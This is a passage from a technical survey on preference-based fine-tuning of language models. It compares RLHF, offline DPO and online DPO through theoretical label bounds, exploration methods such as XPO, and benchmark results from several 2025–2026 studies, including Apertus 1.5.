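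The remaining difference is in dimension. If the reward has 100 features and the policy has 1,000, RLHF needs about a tenth as many labels. Nika and colleagues extend the bounds to deterministic decision processes, in which each action determines the next state, as adding a token does in text generation. They argue that a simple reward in such a process often still requires a complicated policy.

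They also consider a true reward that lies outside the linear class. RLHF then has an additional error that more data cannot remove, while DPO's additional error is at most of order β times the KL divergence between the best policy in its class and the optimal one. They suggest removing DPO's additional error by shrinking β as n grows. However, β times this KL divergence equals the gap in J between the optimal policy and the best policy in the class. As β falls, that gap goes to zero only if policies in the class can get arbitrarily close to the highest possible reward.

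### Searching only the policies that suit simple rewards

The results of Nika and colleagues require the developer to choose a small reward class in advance. Swamy and colleagues propose that training can find a simple reward even when the reward model is as large as the policy. Their hypothesis concerns tasks with a generation-verification gap, where judging a response is easier than producing a good one.

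In a maze, for example, a reward model can learn to recognize routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall from comparisons in which those routes beat all others. A policy has to learn the best direction to move from every cell, including cells that few routes in the data visit.

Theorem 3.1 shows what two-stage training would gain from such a reward. Like the simpler equivalence theorem, it assumes that β = 1 and that an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty. Let R_sim be a set of simple reward functions, and let Π(R_sim) be the set of policies that are each optimal for some reward in R_sim. Two-stage training picks the reward in R_sim that best fits the comparisons, then finds its optimal policy. The theorem shows that this gives the same result as fitting a policy directly to the comparisons using only policies in Π(R_sim).

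This holds because the cancellation that makes DPO possible also makes a reward and its exactly optimal policy predict the same preferences. The optimal policy for the highest-likelihood reward in R_sim is therefore the highest-likelihood policy in Π(R_sim). In the version submitted to ICLR 2026, the theorem requires only that the policy class contain the exact optimum for every reward in R_sim. The original version also required R_sim to contain the log-probabilities of the resulting policy.

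The theorem holds for any set of rewards, simple or not, so proving that two-stage training needs fewer labels requires a separate statistical argument. In standard bounds for a finite class, the number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Searching a thousand simple rewards instead of a trillion policies reduces this logarithm from 27.6 to 6.9, so about a quarter of the labels would be enough. However, restricting the search to R_sim can exclude the best policy if R_sim does not contain a good approximation to the true reward.

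The two-token task is an example of this hypothesis. R_sim contains the rewards with sparse first-token weights, and Π(R_sim) contains the policies whose first-token weights are g plus a sparse list. A DPO learner that penalized distance from g would search the same policies. Swamy and colleagues say it is unclear how to restrict the search this way in general, except by learning a simple reward and then optimizing a policy for it.

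This fits with the argument from the data processing inequality. Both methods have the same information, which leaves many answers possible. A learner that favors simple rewards assumes that some of these answers are more likely to be right. If that assumption is correct, it needs fewer labels than a learner without it. A DPO learner that also favored simple rewards could do equally well without sampling, so the advantage comes from the learner's bias and not from the new samples.

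### Whether training favors simple rewards

The hypothesis depends on trained networks learning simple rewards from fewer comparisons than complicated ones. If the reward model and the policy can express the same functions and training doesn't favor any of them, both methods search the same number of candidates, even if the true reward is simple. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on research into how neural networks generalize.

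Research on how neural networks learn gives only indirect support for the claim that a separate reward model needs fewer labels than DPO. It shows that gradient descent often finds solutions with small weights, that networks tend to learn smooth functions before rapidly varying ones, and that larger networks often don't need more data than smaller ones. These are different kinds of simplicity, and a reward can be simple in one sense but not in another. None of these findings by itself shows that a reward model fitted to human comparisons will need fewer labels.

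Sparsity shows why the kind of simplicity matters. If we train only a linear output layer, using ordinary gradient descent from zero weights, rotating the features into an equivalent set of mixtures leaves the trained layer's predictions unchanged. The true weights can be sparse in one set of features and dense in the other, so this training cannot exploit sparsity. Yao and colleagues' gain from adding an L1 penalty to the last layer is consistent with this. The gain was smaller when they trained the whole network, which could mean that full training already finds simpler rewards, or that sparsity matters less when the features can change.

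DPO has biases too. It starts from π_ref, where the implicit reward of every response is zero, and a short training run tends to keep the policy close to π_ref. This bias may help when π_ref needs only small changes. To show that reward models have the better bias, an experiment would have to vary the complexity of the true reward and the number of labels separately.

The evidence on data size is mixed. Shi and colleagues found that reward learning had a larger advantage with fewer comparisons, as we would expect if it needs fewer labels. Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of a summarization dataset and found that online DPO's lead over offline DPO stayed roughly constant, at 10 to 12 points. They suggest that the reward model may learn more complicated rewards as data increase, while its task remains easier than the policy's. They expect the lead to disappear with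 unlimited data, but their dataset was too small to show when it would begin to shrink.

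## How many new labels are needed, and whether to explore

The data processing inequality limits what a learner can extract from the original comparisons, but fresh labels add new information about human preferences. A developer with a limited labeling budget must choose which pairs of responses to label. The simplest choice is to label pairs sampled from the current policy. Some theorems show that this works far better than labeling pairs from π_ref, others show that it can fail almost completely, and still others show that nothing more elaborate is necessary.

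### How informative a policy's own pairs are

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. π_ref generates A 99 percent of the time and B 1 percent of the time. B's true reward is higher by 1, and β ≈ 0.218, so π* generates each response half the time. A comparison is useful only if the pair contains both responses, which is true of about 2 percent of pairs from π_ref and 50 percent of pairs from π*. Getting the same number of useful comparisons therefore takes about 25 times as many labels with pairs from π_ref as with pairs from π*.

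Feature-based coverage generalizes this ratio. It applies to linear softmax policies, written here as π_θ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(θ·φ(y)), with d features φ(y) for each response. Labelers' choices depend on θ only through differences in features, so a pair with identical features is useless. Let V(π) be the covariance of the features of the responses that π writes, averaged over prompts. The coverage of π* by π is the smallest C for which

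V(π*) ⪯ C · V(π),

which means that no combination of features varies more than C times as much under π* as under π. If φ is 1 for B and 0 for A, the variances are 0.25 and 0.0099, and C is about 25.

This constant is at most the largest ratio of probabilities, which is 50 in the example, and can be far smaller when responses share features.

### How each batch improves the next

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues use this measure to compare offline learning with online DPO. In each round of their algorithm, the current policy writes n pairs, a judge labels them, and DPO fits the next policy to that batch alone, with π_ref as the fixed reference. Let r be the distance between the current θ and the optimal θ*, and let C(r) be the worst coverage of π* by any policy within that distance. Apart from constants and factors for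 dimension, one round gives

(new r)² ≈ C(r) / (β² n).

A policy closer to π* has better coverage, so its batch gives a more accurate estimate, which brings the next policy closer still. In the two-response example, θ is a single number and θ* ≈ 4.6. The table shows four batches of 1,000 pairs, assuming that every estimate misses θ* by one standard error toward π_ref.

| Batch | Probability of B when sampling | Pairs with one A and one B | Error in θ after training |
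|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 20 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 0.089 | 162 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.307 | 425 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.377 | 470 | 0.48 |

Using all 4,000 labels on pairs from π_ref would leave an error of about 1.16. The gains nearly stop after the third batch, because almost half the pairs already contain both responses. After that, only more labels reduce the error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Kim and colleagues' theorems have the same two phases. Let R be the largest distance allowed between θ* and the starting point, and write C for C(R). To bring the error in θ below ε, the number of labels is of order

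offline, from π_ref: at least C/ε²,

online DPO: about max(R²/ε², C ln(R/ε)).

The offline bound applies to every method that learns only from pairs sampled from π_ref, including two-stage RLHF. The table drops all constants and sets C = 1,000, R = 5 and β = 1/R = 0.2. The second column uses the result that KL(π̂ ‖ π*) is at most ε².

| Error in θ | Largest shortfall in J | Labels, offline | Labels, online DPO |
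|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 4,000 | 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 100,000 | 3,900 |
| 0.01 | 0.00002 | 10 million | 250,000 |

Kim and colleagues call this an exponential separation, but the term applies only to the factor that multiplies C, which is 1/ε² offline and ln(R/ε) online. Both totals still grow as 1/ε². As ε shrinks, the ratio between them approaches C/R², which is 40 here. A developer who accepts a J within 0.05 of the optimum saves less than half the labels.

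The figures for online DPO also omit a logarithmic factor. With equal batches, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about six rounds of 250,000 labels each, or roughly 1.6 million in total. Kim and colleagues show that only the first and last batches have to be large if coverage improves quickly enough as the policy approaches π*. The offline figures, however, are lower bounds. Applying the one-round formula to pairs from π_ref gives CR²/ε², so the true gap could be larger than the gap in the table.

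### What the separation assumes

The theorem assumes that the policy class is linear in known features and contains π*, and that the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model. It also assumes that β is of order 1/R, which keeps the range of true rewards bounded. Otherwise the online bound gains a factor that grows exponentially with βR.

The offline lower bound is a worst-case result. Its proof combines nearly uniform optimal policies with a π_ref that rarely generates a response the learner needs data on. If π_ref already covers π* well, C is close to 1 and updating the sampler helps little.

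Online DPO's guarantee also requires a large enough first batch, which comes from π_ref. The required number of pairs is roughly C multiplied by 52e^(4βR), a factor for the dimension, and 1/λ, where λ is the least that any combination of features varies under π*. With βR = 1 and ten features, the factors other than C multiply to at least 284,000, so for C = 1,000 the guarantee would begin at hundreds of millions of labels. The table above therefore shows how the bounds scale, not how many labels a developer should buy.

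Kim and colleagues tested the prediction on TL;DR with a Pythia model and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. In each of the online run's five rounds, the current policy wrote two summaries per post and the judge labeled them. The offline run made five passes over the first round's data. Over five repetitions, online DPO improved quickly, while offline DPO leveled off early and then got worse.

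In a second test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained for general chat. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 started at 32.0 percent. Three rounds of online DPO raised it to 39.8, 43.2 and then 45.4 percent, while three passes of offline DPO raised it to 41.3 percent.

Both methods used labels from the same judge, which removes the difference in label sources that complicated the comparison by Guo and colleagues. However, online DPO received new labels in every round, and in the summarization test it received five times as many as offline DPO. The results therefore show that further rounds of labeling help, but they do not establish the theorem's prediction that online DPO would win with an equal number of labels.

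### When the judge gives scores

A judge that outputs a score gives more information than one that only picks a winner. In the two-response example, one exact pair of scores shows that B is better by 1, while 100 votes between A and B give an estimate of that difference with a standard error of about 0.23. Kim and colleagues prove that when a model is fitted to differences in scores, its error shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n, until it reaches the error in the scores themselves.

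They also warn against replacing the reference policy with the latest policy in each round, as REBEL does. If each round is solved exactly, K rounds multiply π_ref by exp(Kr/β), which is the same as dividing β by K. In the earlier example with three responses and β = 1, two such rounds give the optimum for β = 0.5, and J falls from 0.281 to 0.222. More rounds would put almost all the probability on B. In the chat test, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8 percent in the third round and fell to 42.9 percent by the fifth. A version that subtracted the reward already learned reached 44.1 percent in the fifth round.

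### When the policy never writes the better response

Suppose B is much rarer. Let β = 0.05 and let π_ref generate B with probability e^(−10), about once in 22,000 draws. B's reward is still higher by 1, so π* generates B nearly every time and has a J of 0.5, while π_ref has a J close to 0. A pair of identical responses has no effect on the DPO loss, so online DPO stays at π_ref until B appears, which takes about 11,000 pairs on average. With β = 0.02 and a probability of e^(−25), π* again has a J of 0.5, but B takes about 36 billion pairs to appear.

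Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that, for any β below about 0.087, there is a problem with only two responses in which online DPO can remain at least 1/8 below the optimum for ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds. The same argument covers offline DPO. The failure occurs because the policy never produces the two responses as a pair to be labeled, although a few dozen comparisons between them would settle which is better.

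This does not contradict the result of Kim and colleagues, but their coverage ratio does not reflect the difficulty, which is that pairs from either policy are almost always useless. The coverage of π* by π_ref is 1 because π* writes A as rarely as π_ref writes B, so the features vary equally little under both policies. Their theorem accounts for the difficulty through the factor 1/λ, which is about 22,000 here and multiplies the required batch size.

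Xie and colleagues propose a method called exploratory preference optimization (XPO). In each round, the current policy writes one response, π_ref writes another, and a labeler compares them. The next policy minimizes

L_DPO(π) + α Σ log π(ỹ),

where L_DPO is summed over all comparisons so far and the second sum runs over the responses ỹ that π_ref wrote. The second term lowers the probability of those responses. It is the supervised term of DPO+SFT, the pessimistic method from the section on penalties, with its sign reversed. By the same identity, it favors rewards that fit the comparisons and predict a large improvement over π_ref. Researchers call this optimism. If the prediction is right, the policy is good, and if it is wrong, the next labels expose the mistake. In the example, lowering A's probability can only raise B's, so labelers soon see B.

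With millions of responses, lowering the familiar ones does not show which of the others to try. Xie and colleagues' guarantee therefore depends on coverability, which measures how well one ideal data distribution μ could cover every policy in the class:

C_cov = min over μ of the largest π(y)/μ(y), for any policy π and response y.

Coverability is at most 2 when there are two responses, however rare B is under π_ref. For a class that contains every policy, it equals the number of responses, so the guarantee is useful for language models only if the policies in the class have a lot in common.

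The number of rounds that XPO needs grows as C_cov/ε², where ε is now the shortfall in J. Unlike the bound for online DPO, this bound has no factor of exp(1/β). Minimizing the loss is still difficult, because XPO's extra term makes it non-convex when β is small, and Xie and colleagues do not prove that training finds the minimum. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched other versions of DPO while using much less preference data.

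### Labels and draws are separate costs

In the example with β = 0.05, a developer could avoid most of the labeling because pairs of identical responses need no label. Labelers would see only the pairs that contain B, but the developer would still have to sample about 11,000 pairs from the policy to find the first one.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate these two costs for linear softmax policies. They prove that an algorithm that labels only a small fraction of all responses must sometimes draw about

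min( exp(1/(2β)), C* )

responses, where C* is the single-policy coverage constant, the largest value of π*(y)/π_ref(y). This assumes rewards with a range of 1 and at least 1/β³ features, or 8,000 for β = 0.05. The proof hides one good response among many. A learner can guess values of θ until it finds one that points to this response, which takes exponentially many attempts in high dimensions, or it can draw from π_ref until the response appears. Kim and colleagues describe the lower bounds of both papers as limits on any learner's samples. For labels, that is too strong. XPO can succeed with few labels, although any implementation within this framework would still need many draws.

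Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, limits both the number of labels and the amount of computation. It first draws many pairs of responses from π_ref and collects feedback on a pair only when the difference between the two responses' features is unlike the differences already collected. It then alternates between fitting a reward and collecting feedback on new responses. To generate a response, it draws candidates from π_ref and accepts each with a probability that rises with its estimated reward. Where the estimate is too uncertain, it sets the reward difference to zero.

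The number of labels does not depend on C*. With rewards between 0 and 1, β = 0.1, ten features and a target shortfall of 0.1, the bound is about 10,000 labels, leaving out constants and logarithms. The corresponding bound on draws is C* × 10^10, or ten trillion when C* is 1,000. The trained policy also needs about C* draws per answer. The theorem shows that a method can avoid growth that is exponential in the number of features, but this many draws is far from practical.

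Searching token by token can reduce the number of draws. If each token of a 100-token response is twice as likely under π* as under π_ref, C* is 2^100, about 10^30, but the largest ratio for a single token is 2. The number of draws in a second algorithm from Foster and colleagues depends on this single-token ratio. The algorithm requires π* to be a linear softmax policy at every token, and a reward that is linear in the features of the whole response does not guarantee this.

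### What to compare a new response with

XPO takes the second response in each pair from π_ref. Xie and colleagues note that drawing both responses from the current policy can make exploration fail when β is small, even if π_ref has good coverage. The two-response example suggests why. Suppose π_ref writes B 1 percent of the time and the current policy writes it 99 percent of the time. Only 2 percent of pairs drawn from the current policy contain both responses, compared with 98 percent of pairs with one response from each policy.

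Pairing a new response with one from π_ref is less useful when the π_ref response is much worse. Suppose two candidates have rewards of 9 and 10, and typical responses from π_ref have a reward of 0. Labelers would prefer either candidate to a typical response more than 99.98 percent of the time. Estimating the difference in reward between the candidates with a standard error of 0.5 would take more than 200,000 comparisons against typical responses, but only about 20 comparisons of the candidates with each other.

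This is why XPO's guarantee contains the factor e^(2R_max), where R_max is the largest possible reward. The square of that factor multiplies the number of rounds, by 55 when R_max = 1 and by 485 million when R_max = 5. Xie and colleagues regard exponential dependence on the reward range as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. The calculation suggests that it also depends on the choice of partner, and that a learner could avoid much of it by comparing new responses with other good ones.

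Other methods choose pairs by how informative their labels would be. The algorithm of Xiong and colleagues does this with its second policy, but according to Kim and colleagues, it needs a number of rounds proportional to the number of features and has to recompute that policy in each round. PILAF, the sampling scheme from the section on misspecification, brings the gradient of online DPO closer to that of J, but it does not search for responses that the policy never generates.

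Kim and colleagues propose a sampler that combines offline and online data. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses, chosen to make the features vary as much as possible in every direction. Two rounds and on the order of dR²/ε² labels are enough, regardless of C or λ, when the error is measured in the directions that vary under π*. Developers can prepare the fixed half before training, so the disadvantage of offline data in Kim and colleagues' lower bound comes from sampling it from a poor π_ref. However, the method has to compute a suitable distribution over responses for every prompt, which would be very difficult when the responses are whole texts.

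### When greedy sampling is enough

Wu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about exploration. Their online algorithm fits a reward to all comparisons so far and finds the policy that is optimal for that reward under the KL penalty. The next pair contains one response from this policy and one from π_ref. They call the algorithm greedy because it adds no bonus for uncertainty to the reward estimate.

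They measure regret, the sum of the shortfalls in J over all rounds, and prove that after T rounds it is at most of order

exp(1/β) · D · log(NT),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and D measures how often new pairs can still surprise the learner. The rewards lie between 0 and 1. A regret that grows like log T implies an average shortfall of about (log T)/T, much smaller than the 1/√T of earlier online results for preferences.

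In most decision problems, a greedy learner can stop choosing a good option after a few unlucky trials and so never discover the error. The KL penalty prevents this because every policy the algorithm uses keeps each response at least exp(−1/β) times as likely as it was under π_ref. That factor is about 37 percent when β = 1, but only about two parts in a billion when β = 0.05.

The theorem is therefore compatible with Xie and colleagues' lower bound. The table also includes the two-response example in which π_ref generates B with probability exp(−1/(2β)).

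| β | Rounds for which online DPO can fail (Xie and colleagues) | Average pairs before B appears | Factor exp(1/β) in the greedy bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | β too large for the result | 74 | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 11,000 | 4.9 × 10^8 |
| 0.02 | 259 | 3.6 × 10^10 | 5.2 × 10^21 |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | 2.6 × 10^21 | 2.7 × 10^43 |

The greedy bound gives logarithmic regret, but at β = 0.05 it guarantees nothing useful until T is well above 485 million.

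Wu and colleagues leave open whether the factor exp(1/β) is necessary. The two-response example indicates that it nearly is, at least for a learner that treats A and B as equally good until it has compared them. If π_ref writes B with probability exp(1 − 1/β), J(π*) is about 1.31β, and the regret before B first appears is about 0.24β exp(1/β). Optimistic methods can achieve logarithmic regret without this factor, but their exploration bonuses take a lot of computation.

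In simulations by Wu and colleagues with six responses, greedy sampling had slightly more regret than the optimistic methods, and its regret grew at a similar rate. The simulations used β = 1, where the factor is only 2.7 and exploration should matter little. They do not test the smaller values of β that developers often use.

The theorems also cover preferences that contain cycles, which no reward function can represent. The target is then the equilibrium of a game between two policies, each with a KL penalty, and the shortfall is how much the learned policy can lose to its strongest opponent. Greedy sampling again has logarithmic regret, whereas earlier work had proved only the slower rate.

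### When only the top choice counts

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, uses a different measure of success. Kang looks only at the response with the highest learned reward, and measures how much less true reward it has than the best response. Under this measure, the total regret of greedy online training stays below a constant, however many rounds it runs.

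Identifying the better of two responses takes fewer labels than accurately estimating the difference in their rewards. If B beats A two times in three, the chance that a majority of 100 labels favors A is below 0.3 percent, and for 200 labels it is below 0.001 percent. This chance shrinks exponentially with the number of labels n, while the error in the estimated reward difference shrinks only as 1/√n. An online learner can therefore stop making wrong choices long before it has learned the exact probabilities of π*.

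The same reasoning applies to offline data. Kang proves that comparisons from π_ref bring the expected loss below ε with a number of labels proportional to log(1/ε). Under this measure, the 1/ε² in Kim and colleagues' offline bound disappears. The proved constants are smaller for offline learning, because the online proof has to allow for a sampling policy that differs from π_ref. With rewards between −1 and 1, this multiplies the number of labels in the online bound by e^(8/β), or about 3,000 at β = 1, though nothing suggests that online training actually needs that many more labels.

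The constants also depend on how often π_ref generates the best response. In the example with β = 0.05, a learner has no information about whether A or B is better until it sees a pair containing both, which takes about 11,000 pairs. Its regret can reach thousands before it stops growing. The bound does not grow with the number of rounds, but a worse π_ref can make it arbitrarily large.

Kang's theorems require the best response to beat all others by at least a fixed margin under every reward function the learner considers. Language models can write the same answer with a different comma or synonym, so other responses will often have nearly the same reward as the best one. Kang interprets the condition as applying to candidates that people can tell apart. In Kang's simulation, the true reward function satisfied the condition, but the learner's set of reward functions did not, because it included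 one that rated all responses equally. Regret still leveled off after about 100 rounds for values of β between 1/3 and 1.

A policy can also have no regret in Kang's sense and still score poorly on the standard objective, J. In the three-response example, always answering B has no regret, but its J is −0.223, which is lower than the untrained model's. Kang's result is useful when a developer uses the learned reward to select among candidate responses, but it does not show that the policy has converged to π*.

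The main uncertainty in choosing a training method is how often π_ref writes good responses to real prompts. Foster and colleagues cite several studies in which pretrained models had favorable coverage on tasks of interest. On such tasks, sampling from the current policy can find good responses in a reasonable number of samples, and a developer may gain little from deliberate exploration. The exponential lower bounds matter for responses that a model almost never writes, such as a correct proof of a kind it has not seen.

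## What direct comparisons on language models have measured

The gap between offline and online training varies across experiments on language models. In recent comparisons on chat benchmarks, online training ranges from 30 points better than offline training to 15 points worse. Much of this variation depends on which model wrote the offline responses. In some studies, the model being trained wrote them before training began, while in others they came from different and often stronger models. Some comparisons, such as those between PPO and DPO, change the loss as well as the data.

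### Updating the model that writes the responses

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, keep the DPO loss and vary how often they update the model that generates the training responses. In offline DPO, the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generates all the responses. Online DPO gives the generating model the latest weights after every training step, and semi-online DPO does so every 5, 10 or 100 steps. They also test group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an online method related to PPO. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

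In the math runs, a program checks each final answer against the known correct answer, and every DPO pair has one correct and one incorrect response. In the chat runs, an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scores responses to real user prompts, and each pair consists of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses.

| Training method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
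|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, updated every 5 steps | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

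The first three columns show the percentage of correct answers. GPT-4 Turbo judged the AlpacaEval 2 responses, and the win rates on that benchmark are adjusted for response length. GPT-4o judged the responses on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark.

Online DPO beats offline DPO by 3 to 5 points on math and by 12 to 30 points on chat. Semi-online DPO does about as well as online DPO on math, even when the model that generates responses is updated only every 100 steps. On chat, updating it every 10 steps lowers the score by 1.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.4 on Arena-Hard, and updating it every 100 steps was too unstable to use. Less frequent updates save time because the developer can generate all the responses for the next interval in parallel.

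In the math comparison, the online and semi-online runs differed from the offline run not only in the source of their responses but also in their reference policy, which they replaced with a recent one while the offline run kept the original. This weakens the KL penalty, as it does in REBEL, so the online runs were freer to move away from the starting model. When Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference fixed in online math training, responses sometimes became extremely short and accuracy fell. All the chat runs kept the original reference, so a change in reference policy can't explain their larger gap.

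The chat runs may have used different numbers of labels, however. They trained on 1,000 prompts for up to 1,500 steps with 32 prompts per step, or up to 48 passes over the prompts. Offline DPO can reuse the same scored responses on every pass, while online DPO needs new responses and scores each time. Lanchantin and colleagues do not report how many scores each run used. Their standard errors measure variation in the sampled test answers, not variation between repeated training runs.

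Training with online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered Math500 accuracy from the starting model's 47.4 percent to 35.0 percent. Responses also grew longer, which Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to a bias in the reward model. They limited this by adjusting for length when choosing which checkpoint to evaluate. Training on math and chat prompts together kept most of the gains on both, and Math500 accuracy reached 57.3 percent.

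*CroCo* (2026) reports the opposite result for EuroLLM-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model. It uses the same reward model for offline and online DPO and tests the trained models on Danish tasks. Offline DPO gained about 0.6 points by step 200 and kept that gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and varied more. The paper attributes this to online training increasingly exploiting the reward model's biases as the policy changes. Those biases also affect the offline labels, so this explanation works only if they do more harm on the responses the policy generates later in training. The gap is also tiny, and preference training may do little to improve some of the tested skills, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another.

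An experiment outside language modeling better separates the effect of new samples from the effect of extra labels. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compares offline and online DPO on a protein task, giving both the same number of calls to the scoring program. The TM-score measures, from 0 to 1, how closely a predicted structure matches the target. The methods hardly differ with 100 calls, but with 1,000, online DPO averages 0.708, while offline DPO stays between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. Extra labels cannot explain this gap because both methods had the same budget. The test covers only one protein with five random seeds, so it is weak evidence about language models.

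### The model's own responses against other models' responses

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, compare other models' responses from a public dataset with responses the model being trained has just written. They relabel both sets with the same preference model, PairRM, and train with DPO for two rounds. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

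| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Other models' responses | – | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own responses | – | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Other models' responses | Other models' responses | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Other models' responses | Own responses | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own responses | Other models' responses | 36.4 | about 22 | 5.7 |
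| Own responses | Own responses | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

Llama-3-8B always does better with its own responses. Zephyr-7B does better with other models' responses at first, but after a round of training on those, its own responses become much more useful. Phi-2 does slightly better with other models' responses throughout, but its scores are all so low that the differences mean little.

Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs diverse responses first and good ones later. The models' starting points are consistent with this, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already gone through Meta's full post-training and Zephyr only through supervised fine-tuning. But three models are too few to establish the rule, and they also differ in size and pretraining.

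Li and Khashabi (*SIMPLEMIX*, 2025) find that the task determines whether a model does better when trained on its own responses or on other models' responses. They train two eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 models separately on each source, using equal numbers of pairs labeled by the same reward model. The models write their own responses once, before training, so neither run samples from the current policy. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on its own responses instead of other models' responses raises the win rate by 5.7 points on math prompts and 7.0 on coding prompts, but lowers it by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations.

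These differences nearly cancel in the overall score. On AlpacaEval 2, this model scores 27.3 percent with its own responses, 27.9 percent with other models' responses and 29.4 percent with an equal mix of the two. The other model, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, benefits more from mixing. It scores 15.2 percent with its own responses, 14.2 percent with other models' and 20.6 percent with the mix. Li and Khashabi also found that response length did not explain the task differences.

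*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also starts from Tulu-3-8B-SFT and averages results over six benchmarks. Pairing one of the model's own responses with one from another model scored 1.4 points higher than using only other models' responses and 2.6 points higher than using only the model's own. Other models' responses alone were therefore about 1.2 points better than the model's own, whereas Li and Khashabi found the model's own one point better on AlpacaEval 2. In both studies, a mixture did better than either source alone, and the difference between the two sources was not large for this model.

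### The choices behind Apertus 1.5

Apertus is a family of open models from Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing center. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares offline DPO, online DPO and combinations of the two at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The developers chose online DPO alone for the smaller model and offline DPO followed by online DPO for the larger one.

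Their offline responses came from 24 models with up to 675 billion parameters. A large language model scored them, and each pair contains the best and worst responses to a prompt. Online DPO also pairs the best and worst, but takes them from 8 or 12 new responses generated by the current policy. The table shows results for an intermediate version of the smaller model and for the larger model after its reinforcement learning stage.

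| Model and test | Before DPO | Offline | Online | Offline, then online | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, average of development benchmarks | 51.4 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| 8B, average of held-out benchmarks | 49.3 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| 8B, AlpacaEval | 20.4 | 49.9 | 38.6 | 49.4 | 41.1 |
| 8B, Math500 | 31.6 | 30.4 | 34.6 | 30.4 | 33.8 |
| 70B, average | 54.0 | 56.1 | 55.5 | – | 55.6 |
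| 70B, chat | 19.5 | 39.5 | 24.2 | – | 24.4 |
| 70B, math | 35.7 | 34.2 | 36.0 | – | 35.6 |
| 70B, instruction following | 88.5 | 84.1 | 88.5 | – | 88.6 |

The averages are close, but offline DPO is 11 to 15 points better on chat. Lanchantin and colleagues found the opposite, but their offline responses came from the starting model. Training an 8B model on the best of 24 models' responses exposes it to answers that it could rarely generate, whereas online DPO can only train it on its own answers.

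Length may explain part of the chat gap. The 70B model's average response grew from 253 to 501 tokens with offline DPO and shrank to 231 with online DPO. Xu, Turki and colleagues describe online DPO's responses as short and brittle, so they run offline DPO first.

Before DPO, 10.6 percent of the larger model's responses were degenerate. Offline DPO left that rate unchanged, while online DPO reduced it to 2.2 percent. This fits a general weakness of fixed datasets that *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes. Such datasets may not contain the mistakes a model makes in its own writing.

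The 8B model's developers kept only online DPO because a later comparison, on four final versions of the model, found no advantage from adding offline pairs, and the online-only pipeline was simpler. Cost can lead developers to choose offline training instead. To avoid expensive online reinforcement learning, *OffSeeker* (2026) trains a research agent by offline DPO on about 21,000 pairs of the agent's earlier attempts.

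The Apertus tests are useful for choosing a training recipe but do not isolate the effect of online sampling, because the offline runs used a length-normalized DPO loss and the final offline and online stages used different judges. At 8B, the offline and online DPO averages on the development benchmarks differ by only 0.6 points, which is less than the effect of some routine tuning. In an earlier test, changing the learning rate moved online DPO's average by 1.2 points, and length normalization improved the best offline result by 1.4.

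A programming error also produced an informal control. In the first "online" runs, the initial policy generated all the responses, yet these runs beat offline DPO by 0.7 points. The corrected method led by about the same amount on a different checkpoint. The two tests are not directly comparable, but they give no sign that updating the policy that generates responses caused the online method's lead.

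### Which properties of the pairs matter

Changing the source of the responses also changes their quality. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) separates these effects by varying the quality of one response in each pair while holding the other fixed. Improving the preferred response raises results on every benchmark when the rejected response is held at the lowest quality. Changing the quality of the rejected response has no consistent effect when the preferred response is held at the highest quality.

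This helps explain why weaker models gain less from training on their own responses. Even the best of several answers from Phi-2 may be poor, while other models can provide a good preferred response. This also suggests that the advantage of outside data should shrink as the model being trained becomes closer in capability to the models that produced the data.

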